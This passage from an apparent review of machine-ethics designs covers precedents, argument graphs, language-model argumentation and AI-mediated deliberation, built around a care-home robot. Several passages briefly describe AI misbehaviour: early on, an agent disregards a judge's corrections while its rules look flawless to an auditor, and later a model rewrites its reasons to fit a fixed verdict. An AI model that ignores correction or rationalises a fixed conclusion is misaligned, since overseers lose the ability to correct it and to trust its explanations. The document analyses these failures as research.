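Ignoring the odds can also lead to bad choices. In another test, every run began with the conflict, a collision pushed the person in half the time, and whoever was in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step. The agent made 761 rescues in 1,000 runs and pushed 456 people. If waiting one step had cleared the bridge, the delay would have lowered the rescue rate from about 76% to 68%. Many people would accept that lower rate to avoid a nearly even chance of knocking somebody else into dangerous water. When Dargasz raised the chance of drowning to 30%, the agent rescued 413 people and pushed 450. Its ranking stayed the same because its rules contain facts but no probabilities. Dargasz acknowledges this limit, though it also means that a tiny change in the odds can't reverse the agent's priorities.

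Corrections also don't change how the agent carries out a duty. The judge expected it to stay off a bridge while someone was on it and to rescue whoever had fallen in first. Its networks learned only to avoid pushing people and to rescue the nearest person, because their rewards measured nothing else. The agent's rules already matched the judge's, so it disregarded the judge's objections, and an auditor who read only those rules would have found nothing wrong.

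### Staying consistent with earlier decisions

Baum and colleagues adapted their correction method from Canavotto and Horty's *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022). Canavotto and Horty start from the common law, in which courts develop the law one case at a time, and they discuss a robot childminder that would learn from its employers' decisions in a similar way.

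Each precedent records the facts on both sides, the decision, and the reason for it, which is one or more of the facts on the winning side. A new decision is allowed if it is consistent with the precedents. Two opposite decisions are inconsistent exactly when the reason for each was also present in the other case, because the two decisions then rank the same two reasons in opposite orders.

Suppose Ines has fallen, hit her head, and just started a new sleeping pill. She asks the robot not to tell her doctor. A nurse has it tell the doctor anyway and gives the head injury as her reason. The robot then meets three further cases:

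| New case | May it keep quiet? | May it tell the doctor? |
|---|---|---|
| Head injury; Ines asks for privacy | No | Yes |
| Head injury; Ines asks for privacy, and the robot has promised it | Yes, if the promise is part of the reason | Yes |
| New pill but no head injury; Ines asks for privacy | Yes | Yes |

In the top row, keeping quiet because Ines asked would put her request above a head injury, the reverse of what the nurse did. In the middle row, the promise is new, so the nurse's decision doesn't show how it compares with a head injury. In the bottom row, her reason is missing.

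This partly settles how widely one answer should apply. Chaput's agents repeat a stored action within ranges that the user marks, whereas a precedent applies wherever its reason does. The nurse also controls how widely the precedent applies by how she states the reason. If she had cited the head injury and the pill together, the robot would have been free to keep quiet in the top row.

Precedents also handle some combinations of reasons better than a ranking of single rules. If a head injury has outweighed a request in one case and a promise in another, it remains open whether it outweighs a request and a promise together. But the method assumes that adding a reason to one side never weakens that side. This fails for the runner who enjoys heat and rain together but stays in for either alone. Once heat has outweighed her need for exercise, the method implies that heat and rain together outweigh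 it too. The designer would have to enter "heat with rain" as a separate fact in favour of going. Each fact must also always count for the same side, so a fact that changes sides with the context needs a separate entry for each context.

Adding precedents makes the program only slightly harder to inspect. An auditor can read every precedent and check a new decision by comparing it once with each earlier one. If another nurse contradicts the first, the program can show her the earlier case and prompt her to say whether she sees a difference. Precedents are harder to correct, because the first person's answer binds everyone after her, and if the home later overrules it, someone has to review the decisions that relied on it. Any listed fact can distinguish a new case from a precedent, so a poor list lets the robot disregard a precedent for a trivial reason.

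### Extracting arguments from past choices

Organisations often keep records of what people decided without recording why. Alcaraz offers an algorithm called ARIA that builds an argumentation framework from such records. Each record describes a situation by its attributes and notes whether somebody took a certain action. ARIA then proceeds in four steps:

1. *It creates the arguments.* Every value of every attribute becomes one, such as "the people saved were crossing legally". ARIA divides continuous quantities into intervals.
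2. *It adds the action and a standing objection.* The objection attacks the action, so any argument that attacks the objection supports the action.
3. *It searches for attacks.* Starting with the action alone, it changes one attack at a time and looks for the graph with the fewest wrong predictions. If two graphs make equally many errors, it prefers the one with fewer attacks.
4. *It predicts.* For a new case, it keeps the arguments that match the facts, and predicts that the person will take the action if the action is in the grounded extension.

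Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that doesn't give its reasons. A variant of ARIA also lets arguments support one another directly. These are average accuracies over ten runs:

| Data | Baseline | ARIA | ARIA with supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 95.6% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Breast cancer | 95.1% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| Heart disease | 57.8% | 79.3% | 70.7% |
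| Iris flowers | 96.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Wines | 99.1% | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| Thyroid disease | 93.5% | 94.3% | 97.0% |

ARIA averages 91.5% over all six datasets and the baseline 89.5%, but ARIA's lead comes entirely from the heart disease data. Without that dataset, the baseline averages 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%, a modest loss in return for a graph that people can read.

None of these tasks is moral, but Alcaraz also applied ARIA to 200 choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. Both versions of ARIA reached 98.4%, or about one error in 60 test cases, though Alcaraz reports no baseline for these data. In one scenario, the car can save two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally. Both graphs favour saving the two. One graph's explanation includes both the legal crossing and the fact that the same number of children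 would die either way, which suggests that a difference in the number of children could have changed the result. In the other graph, nothing can override the legal crossing.

The two graphs fit the data equally well but disagree about a moral principle. The data have five attributes with three values each, so there are only 243 possible situations. A designer can list those in which the graphs disagree and ask people about them. With many more attributes, she could only take a sample.

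A graph can also predict someone's choices without containing her reasons. ARIA's basic version can't represent the runner who enjoys heat and rain together. Another version, which adds arguments for absent facts, can represent her choices with five attacks. The standing objection attacks "she stays in". "It is raining" and "it is not raining" both attack the objection. "It is hot" attacks "it is raining", and "it is not hot" attacks "it is not raining". These attacks give the right answer in all four kinds of weather. But on a hot, dry day, the explanation is that she stays in because it isn't raining. She would reject that, so designers should show people the explanations as well as the predictions.

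ARIA recovers patterns that nobody has written down, if somebody recorded the relevant attributes. It also learns whatever prejudices the records contain. A single correction adds only one more record, so it may not change the graph.

### Letting a language model write the arguments

A language model doesn't need a fixed list of attributes. In Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, the model writes the arguments and a fixed formula reaches the verdict. They call such a system an ArgLLM. The model produces one argument for a claim and one against it, and may then do the same for each of those arguments. It scores every argument from 0 to 1. The formula starts from a score for the claim itself and moves it up or down:

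- If the support is stronger than the attack, the score rises by the difference times the distance to 1.
- If the attack is stronger, the score falls by the difference times the score itself.

The claim that the robot should tell Ines's doctor about her fall starts at a neutral 0.5. The model gives 0.8 to the argument for telling, "she hit her head", and 0.6 to the argument against, "she asked for privacy". The claim's score becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, which is above 0.5, so the robot tells the doctor. Ines can see these scores and change the decision by correcting them. If she objects that her request deserves 0.9, the result becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.9) = 0.45, and the robot does not tell the doctor.

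Several arguments on one side add up, but with diminishing effect. Two arguments that each score 0.6 have a combined strength of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. If the robot and Ines's daughter both report the same fall, the formula counts it twice unless the model lowers a score to account for the overlap.

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on true-or-false claims about common misconceptions, general knowledge and medicine, with 500 claims in each set. These are the shares of correct answers with one argument on each side:

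| Model and claims | Asked directly | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, model's own start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, general knowledge | 77% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85% | 74% | 83% |

When the formula starts from a neutral value, the arguments alone determine the result. In 21 of the 22 combinations of models and claims, this was less accurate than asking the model directly. Accuracy mostly recovered when the formula started from the model's own estimate of whether the claim was true.

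The models in that study are old, but a newer one had the same difficulty. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to predict the outcomes of debates, court cases and discussions about deleting Wikipedia articles. Asked directly, the model was right 74.4% of the time, while an ArgLLM was right 65.7% of the time with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two.

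Han and colleagues' method did better, with 78.4%. It writes arguments from each speaker's point of view and scores how sound an argument is separately from how well it bears on its target. This suggests that the ArgLLM did worse partly because its arguments were generic and didn't address what people had said. A robot deciding about Ines should likewise start from what she has said.

Other successors change where the arguments come from or how long they last. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several models. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) gives users an interface for changing the arguments and getting a new verdict. But an ordinary ArgLLM builds a new graph for each question, so Ines would have to repeat her objection the next time. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) addresses this with reusable graphs that a model builds from policy documents,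 so a correction can carry over to later cases.

### Do the arguments drive the verdict?

The formula computes the verdict only from the scores. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising an argument's score never moves the claim's score in the wrong direction, but they don't prove that the change is large enough to alter the verdict. Suppose the model starts by giving 0.9 to "the robot should tell the doctor". Even if Ines raises the score of her request for privacy to the maximum of 1, the result is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.72, and the robot still tells the doctor. The starting score is so high that she can't change the outcome by changing the numbers attached to her objection.

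Han and colleagues' results show how much a starting score can contribute. Their starting score came from a separate decision model, which was right 77.0% of the time by itself. Adding the arguments raised accuracy to 78.4%. Replacing the starting score with a neutral 0.5 lowered it to 74.8%, about the same as asking the first model directly. The arguments helped most when the decision model was unsure. When it was at least 80% confident, they corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones.

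The arguments still had some effect. In a debate about drugs in sport, they raised the winning side's score from 0.385 to 0.526, which made the prediction correct. When Han and colleagues switched off two rebuttals, the score reached only 0.492. Switching off the displayed arguments, one at a time and then all together, is a good test for any such system. If the verdicts never change, the displayed arguments have little influence on them.

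In a second method, for fact-checking, Han and colleagues let more credible evidence attack less credible evidence, compute the grounded extension, and pass it to a language model. The model gives the final answer and can follow the extension or disregard it. On three sets of claims, the extension contained all the evidence in 73%, 82% and 94% of cases, so in those cases it didn't help the model choose between pieces of evidence. On one of those sets, the model was right 78.2% of the time with neither the credibility scores nor the extension, 76.7% with the extension alone, and 80.3% with both.

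Formal proof doesn't settle the question either. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) uses a language model to translate a moral explanation into logic and a theorem prover to check it. If the proof fails, the model rewrites the explanation and tries again, up to three times. In one case, a patient with a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. The conclusion is that you ought to treat him, and the explanation is that his confusion undercuts his refusal as a reason not to treat him. The best combination of model and logic succeeded in 77.67% of 103 cases, 47 of them from bioethics. Some failures were syntax errors, which were more common in the logics designed for obligations than in ordinary predicate logic.

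A successful proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the stated reasons, but the model keeps the conclusion fixed and rewrites the reasons until they support it. An encoder who already knows the verdict can likewise draw a graph that produces it. A designer could check for this by giving the system the opposite conclusion. If it can prove just as easily that you ought *not* to treat the patient, its proofs are not evidence about what to do, though they may still reveal a hidden premise that people can dispute.

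Rewarding a model for good arguments is risky for a similar reason. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that argued about dilemmas from novels such as *Les Misérables* and judged its own arguments in a tournament, whose results were used as the reward for further training. This made models "decisive but pliable", in the words of the paper's subtitle. A robot that is confident in its views but that anyone can talk out of them is poorly suited to looking after Ines, and on some nights a carer would want the opposite.

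### Training on reasons written in prose

Anthropic trains its Claude language models partly on a document it calls a constitution, which explains in ordinary prose how Claude should act and why. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone build weapons that could kill large numbers of people. It warns that training on narrow rules can go wrong. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations might learn that protecting itself from blame matters more than the person it is talking to.

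This is closer than any graph to how McDowell's pupils learn. In prose, designers can use words such as "dignity" without defining them, explain when a consideration loses its force, and avoid assigning a number to each value. So this approach could recover much of what the earlier encodings lose, if the training works.

The evidence that learned judgement carries over to new kinds of cases is encouraging but limited. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is a very different task from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the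 results of separate audits. This last result is the most useful for designers because it shows that a model can learn the right answers to one kind of case without learning anything that carries over to others.

*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) offers similar evidence on a smaller scale. Models made better moral decisions when prompted to reason from values and ethical theories than when asked only for a label, and smaller models improved when trained on the written reasoning. To test whether the reasons themselves cause the improvement, a designer could train two copies of a model on the same cases and verdicts, include the reasons for only one, and test both on cases of a different kind.

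However, Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, because some training carries over to new situations much better than other training. But nobody can yet predict how well particular training will carry over, and it may not do so to the dilemmas that arise in a care home.

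Learned judgement is also harder to inspect. Ines's family can read the constitution, but they can't see which passage, if any, affected what the robot did. According to Lindsey, tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are improving, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them, but they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Even with a shared document, the model may treat like cases differently when people describe them in different words.

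### One correction in five designs

Suppose the robot told Ines's doctor about a fall, although it had promised that she could do so herself. A nurse objects that it should have kept quiet because of the promise. Her objection has a different effect in each design:

| Design | What the objection changes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of reasons | Adds a rule about promises and ranks it above the rule for telling | The promise also wins when Ines is unconscious |
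| Precedents | Binds the robot until a new reason for telling appears | When Ines is unconscious, telling and keeping quiet are both allowed |
| ARIA | Adds one record to the data | The graph stays the same |
| Arguments from a language model | Lowers the score for telling in this case | The starting score is too high, or the next graph leaves out the promise |
| Training on prose | Adds an explanation to the training material | The robot changes too little here, or changes elsewhere too |

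The first three designs can use the objection only if they already have an entry for promises. The two that rely on a language model don't need one, because the model can already recognise a promise. A nurse can't retrain the model herself, but she could add her explanation to its instructions. This would take effect immediately, though she would have to test whether the robot applied it as she meant.

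A combination looks more promising than any of these designs alone. A language model could read the day's record and list the considerations it finds on each side, including some that no designer entered. The robot would then check which decisions the precedents leave open, and ask a person if there is more than one. The model's errors would still matter, because a promise it overlooked couldn't be used to distinguish one case from another. But Ines or the nurse could correct the list, and the correction would apply predictably to later cases. If two nurses gave opposite answers, the program could show them the two conflicting cases and the reason each nurse gave, but it couldn't determine which answer to keep.

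## Leaving questions to group deliberation

If two nurses give the robot opposite answers, a third could break the tie, but her vote wouldn't show which answer was right. Sometimes Ines can settle the matter herself. But if the nurses disagree about whether the robot should keep its promises to residents after a head injury, she can't settle it alone, because the answer will also apply to residents who trust doctors more than she does, or who take drugs that make bleeding dangerous.

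Several questions are better suited to a group than to one user:

- *Which values to encode.* The people who would most miss a value left off the list may never meet the designer.
- *Who counts as affected.* A camera in a resident's room also films her visitors and the night staff.
- *What to do when audiences disagree.* Ines and Paul rank the values differently, and neither can fairly pick the winner.
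- *When to revise.* Anyone who controls the timetable can protect a bad rule by never reopening it.

The second question is awkward because somebody has to choose the group that answers it. *Resource rational contractualism*, a paper on how people reach moral judgements, leaves open who belongs in a moral bargain, such as whether children get a say when their parents decide who will collect them from school. A practical answer is to start with too many people, let anyone claim to be affected, and require the group to give a reason for rejecting a claim.

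A group can also decide things it should leave to individuals. A majority of residents should not decide whether the robot may tell Ines's daughter about Ines's pad. At most, they should adopt a rule that the robot asks each resident, which leaves this decision to Ines.

### From a referral to a revised framework

The care home could handle the nurses' disagreement like this:

1. *Referral.* Either nurse sends the group the question and the cases behind it. The manager sets a temporary rule with an expiry date, for example that the robot fetches the nurse on duty and leaves the call to her.
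2. *Private reasons.* Residents, relatives, carers and a doctor each write down an answer and their reasons before seeing anyone else's.
3. *A draft graph.* A carer or a language model turns the reasons into arguments, and each author checks that the entry says what she meant.
4. *Discussion.* Members dispute the arguments, add new ones and look for options that nobody has listed.
5. *A recorded decision.* The record includes the reasons that won, the objections that lost, who still disagrees, and which new facts would reopen the question.
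6. *Revision.* The designer encodes the decision, runs the new framework on old cases, and shows the group every case whose result has changed.

The last step matters because the members can't be expected to read the code. They may agree that "promises give way in emergencies" and then find that the robot treats every fall as an emergency.

Some decisions should stay out of the framework. If Carla lets Hal off his debt, a rule that debtors in his position owe nothing would take away the choice she had just exercised. Bargains are also a poor source of rules. If Paul accepts the others' view on promises because they agree to phone him every Sunday, the agreement settles the quarrel, but the phone calls are not a reason for or against keeping promises. If the group splits seven to six and neither side has persuaded anyone, the designer should record the question as open and have the robot keep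 asking. For thick concepts such as dignity, the group can store its cases and reasons without trying to define the concept.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiments on this kind of procedure, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built a mediator from language models and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Across the experiments, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

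Members of a group, usually five people, first wrote their opinions in private. One model drafted many group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a ranked-choice voting rule used those predictions to pick which statements to show the group. The members ranked these and wrote criticisms of the winner. The machine then produced revised statements, which the members also ranked.

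In 75 groups, an extra participant competed with the machine as mediator. Members preferred the machine's statement to the person's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, though they could earn a bonus for winning.

The effect on opinions matters more here. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. This gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change when other participants only read and rated one another's opinions. Opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation rather than from anything special about the machine.

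The machine took minority opinions into account. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. People's views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, over three weekly sessions, and again found that agreement increased. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. But these sessions had no expert testimony, and the machine did not check facts, so a group that shared a false belief could have produced a well-written statement of it.

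### Larger groups and questions about AI

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to include 1,000 people. Participants would sit at 100 tables of ten, and an AI mediator would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among those ten groups. People could inspect the statements at every level. But an objection shared by 100 people could disappear at the first level if one of them sat at each table, because each would be outnumbered nine to one.

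People's time is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. People must also be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A group that uses AI to run its discussion of a care robot could therefore lose the people most likely to object to the robot.

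These experiments dealt with public policy. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, an early attempt to involve the public in deciding how an AI system should behave. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 short statements to the website Polis and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, then rewrote those with broad support as principles for training a model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported in 2024 that this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

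This showed that public input can change a model without making it less capable. But the participants voted on statements without discussing them, and the method dropped statements that divided them, which would have most needed discussion. OpenAI's exercise of August 2025 was also closer to a survey than a deliberation. Over 1,000 people from around the world judged possible answers to sensitive questions, and OpenAI changed parts of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, where their judgements differed from it.

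### Agreement and good judgement

A group can agree on a mistake. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) examined 100 groups of people working on a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. By one way of counting, 24 groups ended in full agreement, 11 on the right answer and 13 on a wrong one.

Shao then replayed the discussions with language models, giving each model one participant's initial answer. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51.1% reached full agreement. The simulated groups did so 85.2% of the time in an ordinary mode and 95.6% in a mode that reasons before answering. When Shao replaced the familiar cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of the simulated groups in the reasoning mode agreed, and 74% of the simulated groups in that mode agreed on a wrong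 answer.

Shao tested only a few models, and the puzzle has a correct answer, which moral questions may not have in the same sense. Shao's result is still a reason not to use simulated residents to predict whether real ones would agree. *Agora* (2026) found a similar gap between support and quality when students wrote policy statements meant to win broad support. Students with a limited version of the tool could match the predicted support for statements written with the full version, but only by writing worse statements.

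Some critics object to making agreement the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that a machine optimised for consensus may work against deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. A care home could therefore ask for two statements, one on what the members agree about and one on what still divides them.

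Judging the quality of a moral discussion requires some other measure. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that scores the discussion itself with an automated version of an established index of discourse quality. Before an anonymous group discussion, participants watch a seven-minute video, follow written instructions for reflection, or reflect in conversation with an AI system. The care home could use simpler checks, namely whether Paul can state Ines's reason in a way that she accepts, whether anyone asked the doctor about the medical claims, and whether residents who missed the meeting raise an objection that isn't addressed in the record.

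### Cheap rules and costly agreements

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, argue that everyone affected by a decision would ideally negotiate an agreement that benefits them all. Since that is usually too slow (a care home can't hold a meeting every time somebody falls), a machine should approximate the agreement by the least resource-intensive method that is accurate enough. It can apply a rule, simulate the negotiation, or bring the actual people together.

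They measure mutual benefit by the Nash product, which multiplies together each person's gain in utility compared with having no agreement. If anyone gains nothing, the product is zero, however much the others gain. Suppose two people are dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the product is 0 × 20 = 0. An equal split produces a total of only $15 but the largest product, 5 × 10 = 50.

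The machine then chooses the method with the highest expected product after subtracting the method's cost. This captures why a meeting can be worth holding when the machine knows little about what people want. But the subtraction has a flaw, which some invented numbers for a decision about Ines and Paul bring out:

| Method | Expected product | Cost | Result | Result if Paul's scale is ten times as large |
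|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a rule | 40 | 1 | 39 | 399 |
| Simulate a negotiation | 45 | 3 | 42 | 447 |
| Hold a meeting | 48 | 20 | 28 | 460 |

One attraction of Nash's method is that multiplying all of Paul's utilities by ten doesn't change which agreement has the largest product. But it affects whether a meeting is worth the cost, because the products grow while the cost stays the same. A designer therefore has to fix a common scale after all, or choose the method in some other way.

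Levine and colleagues tested the idea by giving four models that are now old 240 invented cases in which an AI agent could break a rule. In half of the cases, breaking it caused little harm and benefited everyone. In the other half, it caused more harm and benefited only the rule-breaker. Models told to follow rules did badly on the first half. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost perfect on both halves but produced the most text. Models told to choose between the methods fell in between on accuracy and the amount of text they produced.

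This shows that models can adjust their effort when told to. It is weaker evidence about moral judgement, because the researchers defined the right answer as the one that achieves mutual benefit, which the simulated negotiation is designed to find. The right answer in every hard case was also to break the rule. The test included no strange, high-stakes cases where the rule should have been followed, and no ordinary-looking cases where it should have been broken.

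### Cases that look ordinary

The instructions in that experiment told the model to apply a rule if the case was standard *or* the stakes were low, and to simulate a negotiation only if the case was unusual *and* the stakes were at least moderate. Three cases from the care home would cause trouble:

- *The forgotten promise.* The robot has no entry for its promise to let Ines tell her doctor, so her fall looks like a standard case for the rule that says to call.
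- *The evening lie.* A resident with dementia asks every night when her husband is coming. He is dead, and the robot says "soon" because that calms her. Each reply has low stakes, but after a year she has heard it 365 times.
- *The signed form.* Ines agrees to a camera in her room because the home would otherwise ask her to leave.

Applying rules only to standard, low-stakes cases would help with high-stakes cases that look familiar, but it wouldn't reveal the promise. To find it, the home needs people who can object and a habit of reviewing randomly chosen ordinary decisions. If a forgotten promise affects 2% of the decisions the robot makes by rule, a group that reads 100 of them has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one that was affected. The group would have to include someone who knew about the promise, because the record doesn't mention it.

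The evening lie needs a different remedy. The designer should assess the stakes of the practice as a whole, rather than of each reply, and bring it to the group once. Relatives may well decide that the lie is kind, but they should have the chance to suggest that the robot ask her about her husband instead.

Simulating a negotiation makes no difference to the signed form. Suppose a room without a camera is worth 10 to Ines, a room with one is worth 7, and leaving is worth 0. The camera deal is 7 better than leaving, so the machine counts it as a benefit. *Resource rational contractualism* acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a worker who accepts terrible conditions because she has no better option. The group should ask whether the home should be allowed to threaten Ines with eviction. *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin's commentary on that paper,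 suggests a version of contractualism for AI based on impartial deliberation, which fits this case better because a fair-minded group wouldn't have to take the threat as given.

The theory has the most trouble with those who cannot bargain. The founding paper mentions infants, and Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, adds that the theory cannot easily explain our judgements about animals and people not yet born. A designer who uses the theory to divide up the work should therefore appoint someone to represent residents who can't speak and those who will arrive next year.

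### Graphs that people can dispute

A graph can help a group even if nobody lets it decide. Suppose the members discussing promises after a head injury have entered three arguments about Ines:

- T (health): tell the doctor tonight, because she hit her head.
- K (trust): let her tell the doctor tomorrow, because the robot promised.
- H: a nurse can check on her every hour, so the head injury is not a reason to call tonight.

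T and K attack each other, and H undercuts T. If H stands, T fails and K is accepted whether health or trust ranks higher. The group can therefore postpone the argument about values and examine H first. Paul, who wants the robot to call, can dispute three different things:

| What Paul disputes | His objection | What the group has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A premise | The night nurse is alone and can't check every hour | Who is on duty |
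| An attack | Ines takes blood thinners, and hourly checks can miss slow bleeding | Whether checks are enough for residents like her |
| A ranking | Her health matters more than a promise | Nothing, unless H fails |

If the doctor confirms the point about blood thinners, H fails and the conflict between health and trust returns. A carer might then suggest that the robot stop making that promise to residents on blood thinners, or that it tell them head injuries are an exception when it makes the promise. This would prevent most such conflicts. No rule for evaluating the three arguments would have produced this suggestion, which is a good reason to end with a discussion rather than an extension.

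Researchers on contestable AI study how people can challenge a system's decisions and get them changed. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues argued in "Contestable AI Needs Computational Argumentation" (2024) that such systems must be able to explain themselves in stages, assess a person's objection, and revise the decision if the objection succeeds. Graphs suit this work because each objection has a specific target. But a right to object is worth little if nobody has to reply. The home could require a written answer within a week and, if none arrives, suspend the disputed rule unless that would endanger someone.

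People should be able to contest the mediator too. The Habermas Machine relies on predictions of how each member would rank the statements, and those predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions about themselves.

### Artificial moral advisers

An artificial moral adviser helps people reach their own decision. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin, 2023) describes three roles for such an adviser. As an observer, it points out a dilemma that the user hasn't noticed, for example that running the washing machine now would mean burning more coal. As an organiser, it gathers the relevant information, including things the user knows but isn't thinking about. As an expert, it suggests how to resolve the dilemma.

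How much an adviser can help depends on why the decision is hard. Tassella and colleagues distinguish three sources of difficulty. We may have missed a fact or a consequence, and then information helps directly. Our values may conflict, as when a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault. Or exactly the same reason may support each option. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will die, and no information would give her a reason to pick one over the other.

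For the care home, the organiser is probably the most useful and the expert the riskiest, because of automation bias. The adviser could wait until members have written down their reasons, then begin with facts and objections nobody has mentioned. In 2020, Lara and Deckers proposed a similar assistant that asks people Socratic questions instead of answering for them. Tessler and colleagues warn that one-to-one coaching can build rapport and so make manipulation easier, which is a reason to let the whole group see the questions the adviser asked each member.

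### Missing voices, polarisation and delay

All the members of a group may lack the same perspective. Young's and Sanders's criticisms of who gets heard in debate apply to any meeting, and a group of healthy relatives may not realise what it is like to need a stranger's help with washing. It helps to invite more kinds of people and to publish the group's reasons so that outsiders can object. Neither step helps with a harm that nobody can yet name, so the group should also reopen questions when complaints accumulate, even if none fits the existing list of values.

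Discussion can also make people more extreme. In 2005, Hastie, Schkade and Sunstein had about 60 people in Colorado discuss topics such as climate change and same-sex civil unions in groups from their own, mostly like-minded towns. Liberal groups generally became more liberal and conservative groups more conservative, and views within each group became more alike. The usual remedies are mixed groups, balanced information and a moderator. A meeting of relatives alone would be a bad way to decide about bedroom cameras, since most relatives worry about falls and none of them would be filmed.

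Delay is harder to excuse. Tessler and colleagues describe public consultations on how the United States allocates kidneys, which produced a widely praised ten-variable formula but took 20 years. Patients who did badly under the old system couldn't wait that long. Temporary rules shorten the delay for people at risk, and an expiry date makes the rules less likely to become permanent by neglect. When a question is urgent, the group can settle the most dangerous cases first, such as residents on blood thinners, and leave the rest for later. Someone still has to decide who bears the risk in the meantime, and the record should show who made that decision.

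### Deferring to the group

A carer who simply follows the group's answer, even a good one, may not understand why it is right, and the philosopher Alison Hills argued in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009) that such understanding matters more than knowledge. In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. Someone who understands can explain the reasons in her own words and use them to reach the right conclusion in similar cases. She can also act for those reasons, which Hills considers necessary for an action to have moral worth.

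Other philosophers defend deference. Paulina Sliwa argues that relying on moral advice is often no worse than relying on other advice, and that it can be wise for someone who knows she is biased or upset. David Enoch points out that refusing to defer can put other people at risk. If a tired carer has good reason to think the group's judgement is better than hers, Ines should not have to bear a risk because the carer wants to work it out for herself.

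Ines needs the right decision tonight, and the carer needs to understand it before a different case comes up. A carer who knows only that the robot calls the doctor for residents on blood thinners won't know what to do about a resident with a clotting disorder, but one who also knows that the worry is slow bleeding probably will. The home can check whether carers understand by giving them a new case with the group's reasons but not its answer. If most of them get it wrong, the group may have recorded its reasons badly or reached its answer for reasons it did not write down.

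Deference can also be partial. Paul can follow the rule because the group listened to him and decided fairly, and still believe the rule is wrong. He can keep his own understanding of the question, and he is likely to notice if one of the facts that would reopen it turns up.
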